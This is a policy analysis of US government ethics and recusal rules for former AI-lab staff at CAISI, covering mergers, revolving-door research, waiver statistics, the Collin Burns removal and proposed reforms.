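CAISI could reduce the problem by freezing the test version before Lab A submits its model. It should also train a second person to maintain the software and keep a record of every change. The engineer can then improve the next version for all labs without deciding how to score Lab A's current model.

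### Informal calls from former colleagues

A gatekeeper can redirect official email but not a text message to the engineer's personal phone. A former teammate might ask whether CAISI has finished testing the lab's new model, or complain that one of the test questions is unfair. The engineer may still meet the teammate for dinner but should not discuss the test.

As soon as a caller asks about unfinished work, the engineer should say that they can't discuss it, refer the caller to the replacement and tell the ethics official. Potts suggests that it may be appropriate to document contacts that get past screening. A two-line email with the date, the caller's name and the subject would usually be enough.

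The engineer can prevent many of these calls by telling former colleagues about the recusal in the first week. CAISI can also give Lab A an official contact so its staff don't call the engineer.

### Labs that merge or change their names

A recusal notice can go out of date while the recusal is still in force. If Lab A changes its name, it is still the researcher's former employer, but an email filter that searches for the old name will miss its messages, so the gatekeeper needs both names.

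A merger can change which matters the recusal covers. Suppose Lab A buys 60 percent of a start-up's voting shares in 2027. That gives Lab A control under the Standards, so the start-up now counts as part of Lab A. Read literally, the covered-payment rule would keep the researcher in the calendar above out of the start-up's tests until February 20, 2028, even though they never worked there.

If Lab D buys Lab A and keeps it as a subsidiary, the researcher must still stay out of Lab A's party matters. The regulations don't say what happens if Lab D absorbs Lab A. Lab D would probably take over Lab A's contracts and debts, so it would be safer to treat Lab D as the former employer. A researcher who still had shares or an unpaid bonus might also have a financial tie to Lab D. None of these changes would restart the one-year or two-year period.

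The ethics official should review the list when a merger is reported, a company changes its name, or an unfamiliar company appears on a test agreement. The researcher should then send a revised notice to the supervisor, replacement and gatekeeper. The notice should keep the original end dates unless the researcher's own financial ties have changed.

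## Do the rules guard against bias, and at what cost in recruits?

Recusal keeps new arrivals away from the company they know best for a year or two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strongly officials favor companies they have ties to, and on how many useful people the rules keep out of government. Research on drug review, defense and other fields provides some evidence about favoritism, but there is less evidence about recruitment. The best-known case at CAISI, the removal of Collin Burns, seems to have had little to do with the ethics rules.

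### Evidence of favoritism at other agencies

Like CAISI testers, the outside experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge one company's product on technical evidence. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those whose only financial interest was in the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If members without ties had split evenly, those odds would mean about 60 percent and 83 percent support, respectively.

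Members with interests in both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias. An AI researcher with ties to several rival labs might also have less reason to favor any one of them, but the covered-relationship rule makes no allowance for that.

The study measured current financial interests, not past jobs, so for CAISI it better supports strict treatment of an official who still owns a lab's stock than a year's recusal for one who has sold everything. The evidence is also limited because companies may choose advisers who already think well of their drugs, in which case the payments did not cause the votes.

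Studies of officials who came from industry are less precise. *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (Gormley, 1979) found that Federal Communications Commission members who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to vote for the industry's position, though party affiliation mattered more. Neither impartiality rule is meant to prevent this kind of sympathy for a whole industry. An engineer from Lab A who thinks the government worries too much about AI could be lenient with every lab without breaking either rule.

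Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, studied share prices when six administrations announced Senate-confirmed appointments to the Defense Department. Shares in the appointees' companies rose by more than market movements would explain, while shares in close competitors did not, so investors apparently expected the appointees' companies to gain. They may have doubted that recusals would work, or expected gains from decisions that a recusal would not cover, such as which kinds of weapons to develop. The study measured investors' expectations rather than officials' conduct, and its method would not work for an AI lab without publicly traded shares.

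Other research looks at officials' future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), which covered 336 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers and 284 civil cases, found that the prospect of a private-sector job generally went with tougher enforcement, perhaps because a strong record impresses employers. It also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers who moved to firms that defend clients against the commission.

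Neither impartiality rule covers a tester at CAISI who only hopes to work for a lab one day. This matters because people also leave CAISI for the labs. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, Goldman reports. Nothing suggests that she favored the company while in office.

None of these studies measures how quickly loyalty to a former employer fades, so the research gives little reason to prefer either the one-year or the two-year period.

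### How many officials receive authorizations and waivers

The best public count of impartiality authorizations is almost a decade old. In April 2017 the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) asked agencies for every authorization and waiver they had given appointees over the previous 12 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Government Ethics* tabulates the answers:

| Type of release, May 2016 to April 2017 | Number |
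|---|---|
| Authorization under the covered-relationship rule, 5 CFR 2635.502(d) | 33 |
| Waiver under the covered-payment rule, 5 CFR 2635.503(c) | 1 |
| Waiver under the financial-conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1) | 8 |

The Justice Department granted 13 of the 33 authorizations, and the Trump White House granted the only covered-payment waiver. The Commerce Department does not appear in the table. Of the 136 agencies, 126 reported no releases of any kind.

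These numbers are too low for the government as a whole because the request covered only appointees, so an authorization for a career employee such as a CAISI engineer would not have counted. The single covered-payment waiver also predates the 2024 amendment, which required recusal for more payments.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) depends on agencies to report accurately. Government Executive's *Newly Released Agency Ethics Waivers Leave Much Unanswered* (2017) reports that OGE learned that year that the Justice and State Departments had failed to send in some Obama-era waivers. OGE released the impartiality authorizations it collected in response to the Freedom of Information Act, so the public can at least read the reasons for them.

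Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026), in *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, counted 249 criminal-statute waivers in 2025, up from an average of 120 a year from 2021 to 2024. Their analysis for the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center uses agencies' answers to OGE's annual questionnaire. It gives no number for impartiality authorizations and does not separate out officials from AI companies. The increase may mean that agencies have become more lenient, or that more of their new officials arrive with financial interests.

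Some of the documents that such numbers rely on are also hard to get. In July 2025 the Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked OGE to investigate and compel the release of ethics records that agencies had not handed over. The records included financial-conflict waivers for 69 officials at the Federal Trade Commission and various records for 36 at the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the US Tech Force.

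Even a current total of authorizations would not be enough to judge how the rule works. If the Commerce Department authorized three former lab employees in a year, it would look generous if four had asked but strict if 40 had. A total of zero could mean that everyone recused themselves properly or that nobody raised the question. Outsiders would also need the number of requests and refusals, and the limits attached to each authorization.

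### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. News accounts agree that another candidate, Chris Fall, replaced him within days, but they differ on whether Burns had started the job.

The most detailed account of Burns's removal is a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). According to the Post's unnamed sources, Burns started work on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. The Associated Press story on ABC News also describes a director who was hired and fired within days.

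Mitchell, writing that Thursday, gave a milder account in which the Commerce Department selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell gives no reason for the decision. The story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but that wording has since been changed, with a note at the end about the change.

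The two versions can both be true, since a new director's first week includes a lot of onboarding. The impartiality rules bind federal employees, so they applied to Burns only if his appointment had taken effect, and then for about four days. Most of the accounts suggest that it had.

The reported objection was political. Anthropic had told the Pentagon it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were in a legal fight, according to MeriTalk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

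None of these accounts mentions an ethics finding against Burns, a refused authorization or an asset he would not sell. The impartiality rules would have called for him to recuse himself rather than be removed, but they do not protect a director from losing the job over a political objection.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the specific justification for the decision. In his letter, posted on the website of the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna wrote that many believe hostility toward Burns's former employer drove it.

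Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thought it was obvious that Burns had been removed because of the Anthropic connection, and called the removal an "own goal". In social media posts that Slashdot quotes, Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face".

### What recusal would have required of Burns

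According to MeriTalk, Burns's LinkedIn profile lists him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024. The accounts do not give his last day there. If he left on Friday, April 17, 2026, he would have had to consider recusing himself from matters in which Anthropic was a party until April 17, 2027. For a director, this would nearly always have led to recusal.

Unless the two jobs overlapped, Burns had left OpenAI by December 2024, so his one-year tie to that company ended at least four months before he joined CAISI. He could have overseen tests of OpenAI's models from his first day if the company owed him nothing and he owned none of its stock.

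Ball's remark about stock leaves out details that an ethics official would need. If Burns forfeited unvested Anthropic stock or sold vested shares, the stock no longer created a conflict. If Anthropic learned of the government job and then paid him to make up for the loss, the payment might have required a two-year recusal. There is no report of such a payment. If he still had vested shares when he started, the financial-conflict statute could have barred him from general work on frontier AI as well, until he sold them.

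Burns would have handed CAISI's relationship with Anthropic, one of its five main testing relationships, to someone else. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnership was still active (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Burns could have directed work with the other four companies, and also the drafting of general standards if Burns owned no Anthropic stock.

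CAISI's work with Anthropic turned out to be unusually important. CAISI seems to have tested the company's model before the June export controls, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities, according to Transformer. After the controls took effect, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Burns would have needed to have a substitute do all of this unless the agency designee authorized him to take part. The designee would have had trouble justifying that for a director who had left Anthropic two months earlier, while the company was in a dispute that could stop it from selling its newest models.

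So recusal would have been possible, but the office would have lost its director's help on its most prominent case of the year. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome anyway.

Fall probably needed to recuse himself too. He had most recently spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research non-profit that runs a cybersecurity center for NIST. MITRE's contracts are much less central to CAISI than Anthropic's models, so his recusal would have been easier to manage.

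### Are the rules too weak?

When an engineer's one-year recusal ends, many former teammates will still work at the lab, and the lab may still use systems the engineer built. Critics can fairly say that a year is a short time for such ties to weaken.

Supporters of the one-year limit can reply that any fixed period is arbitrary and that the catch-all provision can still cover a close friend or the engineer's own past work, though it relies on officials to raise these ties themselves. The case for a longer recusal is also weaker when an engineer has no money at stake, since the FDA study found bias among people with current financial interests.

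A longer period would not help with the general matters that neither rule covers. Review by other officials gives some protection there, but only to the extent that the reviewers are independent, which is hard to guarantee at CAISI if several of them come from the same labs.

Secrecy is the easiest weakness to fix. Officials have some claim to privacy, since an authorization may discuss a spouse's job or an unpaid bonus, but the agency could remove those details and publish the company's name, the permitted work and the reasons. OGE has already posted waivers of President Obama's ethics pledge on its website. A records request is a poor substitute for publication because the requester has to guess that an authorization exists.

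The rules also depend on ethics officials to apply them. Dylus-Yukins and Payne report that the executive branch had 274 fewer full-time ethics officials in 2025, and that 40 percent of ethics programs said they needed more resources. The White House went from 18 ethics officials to four. With fewer staff, ethics offices have less time to read a lab's stock plan or ask when its board approved a payment. An official who should have recused may then start work because nobody spotted the problem.

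### Do the rules cost too many recruits?

It is hard to know how many AI researchers decide against federal work because of these rules, since people who never apply leave no record. The burden the rules place on an office that hires AI researchers is easier to estimate.

Suppose an engineer leaves one of CAISI's five partner labs a month before starting a two-year federal job, and the office divides its testing evenly among the five. Without a covered payment, the engineer is recused from testing that lab for 11 of the 24 months, and so misses about 9 percent of the lab testing done during the job. With a covered payment received on departure, the recusal lasts 23 months and the share rises to about 19 percent. An ordinary tester can fill the time with other work, so the recusal does little harm to the office's work unless the engineer has a skill that nobody else there has.

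Recusal is a bigger problem for leaders, as the Burns case illustrates. A director can't swap assignments with a colleague as staff can, and may have to sit out the office's biggest dispute because it involves their former lab. One answer is to hire people who left industry earlier. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led model alignment at OpenAI but left in 2021, so his old job no longer created a covered relationship when he joined the government in 2024.

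Stock is often a bigger obstacle to recruiting than recusal, especially if it is in a private lab and hard to sell. The financial-conflict statute causes that problem, so relaxing the two impartiality rules would not solve it. A researcher can sometimes avoid losing unvested stock by accepting a two-year recusal.

Other problems probably deter more people than the impartiality rules do. Lawfare notes that the White House reported 250 AI hires by October 2024, and that the next administration announced plans in February 2025 to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Federal jobs also pay far less than the labs do. Since the Burns case, a candidate from a lab has to consider whether the White House will object to the lab itself, and an ethics agreement can't resolve that objection.

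Each recusal is more disruptive because CAISI is small. It has about $15 million this year, including part of a government loan, while Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. If CAISI had three biological-weapons specialists from different backgrounds, one could sit out a test without stopping it. Hiring more people would make recusals less disruptive without weakening either rule.

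### The two-year pledges

Recent presidents have tried longer recusals. President Biden's Executive Order 13989, issued in January 2021, required political appointees to sign an ethics pledge stricter in several ways than the regulations.

| | Regulations now | Biden's 2021 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nearly all executive-branch employees | Full-time political appointees |
| Which former employers count | Those the official worked for within the last year | Those the official worked for in the two years before appointment |
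| Length of recusal | One year from resignation | Two years from appointment |
| Work covered | Party matters | Party matters, and most meetings with the former employer |
| Payments only for people entering government | Allowed, but a covered payment requires a two-year recusal | Prohibited if in cash or given in place of cash |

The regulation's one-year recusal starts when an official leaves the lab, while the pledge's two-year recusal starts when a political appointee joins the government. That difference matters as much as the lengths. A political appointee who left a lab on March 1, 2027, and joined the government on April 1 would be recused until March 1, 2028, under the regulation and until April 1, 2029, under the pledge. An appointee who joined 18 months after leaving the lab would have no recusal under the regulation but a full two years under the pledge.

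If the pledge had applied to Burns, it would have barred him until April 2028 from matters in which Anthropic was a party. It might also have barred him from OpenAI's, if he was still working there after April 20, 2024. A director recused for two years from matters involving two of five partner labs would have trouble running a testing office. The pledge would not have bound most of CAISI's engineers, because they are not political appointees.

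The ban on special payments, often called "golden parachutes", is simpler than the covered-payment rule because nobody has to track a recusal. It would have stopped an appointee from accepting a lab's $50,000 bonus for joining the government. It is less clear whether the ban covers stock that vests early, since the stock may not replace a cash payment. Under the ban, the appointee also loses any compensation reserved for people entering government. Allowing the payment and limiting the work, as the regulation does, seems more practical for an engineer with scarce skills, but a ban may serve the agency better when a director would otherwise be recused from matters involving a major lab for two years.

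Neither the pledge's ban on special payments nor its longer recusal period would have closed the gap for general standards. The former-employer clause mentioned regulations, but its definitions limited it to matters in which the former employer was a party or represented a party.

President Trump's 2017 pledge contained a very similar two-year clause. The Congressional Research Service records waivers of that clause for whole groups, including all appointees in the Executive Office of the President and everyone in the executive branch who had worked at the law firm Jones Day. The strength of a strict pledge therefore depends on how waivers are granted.

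Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, without replacing it that day, and no later pledge appears to be in force. Ethan Klein's 2025 ethics agreement contains the regulation's one-year recusal for former employers. A new president could restore the two-year version by executive order, so appointees who join near a change of administration should check the rules again after the inauguration.

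### Proposals in Congress

Two recent proposals would change CAISI, but Transformer doesn't mention any change to the former-employer rules in either. The House Science Committee's AI Security and Innovation Act would write the office into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

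More money would let CAISI hire substitutes, so recusals could cause trouble less often. The draft act could make trouble more common, because it would also have the office license and oversee organizations that audit AI models. Each licensing decision would be a party matter, so a recruit from an auditing firm would have to consider recusal from that firm's application, much as a recruit from a lab has to consider recusal from that lab's tests.

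Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy. The Energy Secretary would then decide on covered-payment waivers instead of the Commerce Secretary. Dylus-Yukins and Payne list Energy among the departments whose chief ethics official is a political appointee who appears to have no previous federal ethics experience, so a move would not necessarily strengthen oversight.

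A rule change for AI offices could stop recent arrivals from leading work on a standard that applies to fewer than, say, ten companies, while still letting them answer technical questions. It would not have to extend recusal to every general matter. Publishing authorizations would be less burdensome than that change and could begin without new legislation. It would also show whether the present rules keep former lab employees out of the most important tests, or whether agencies routinely authorize them to take part.
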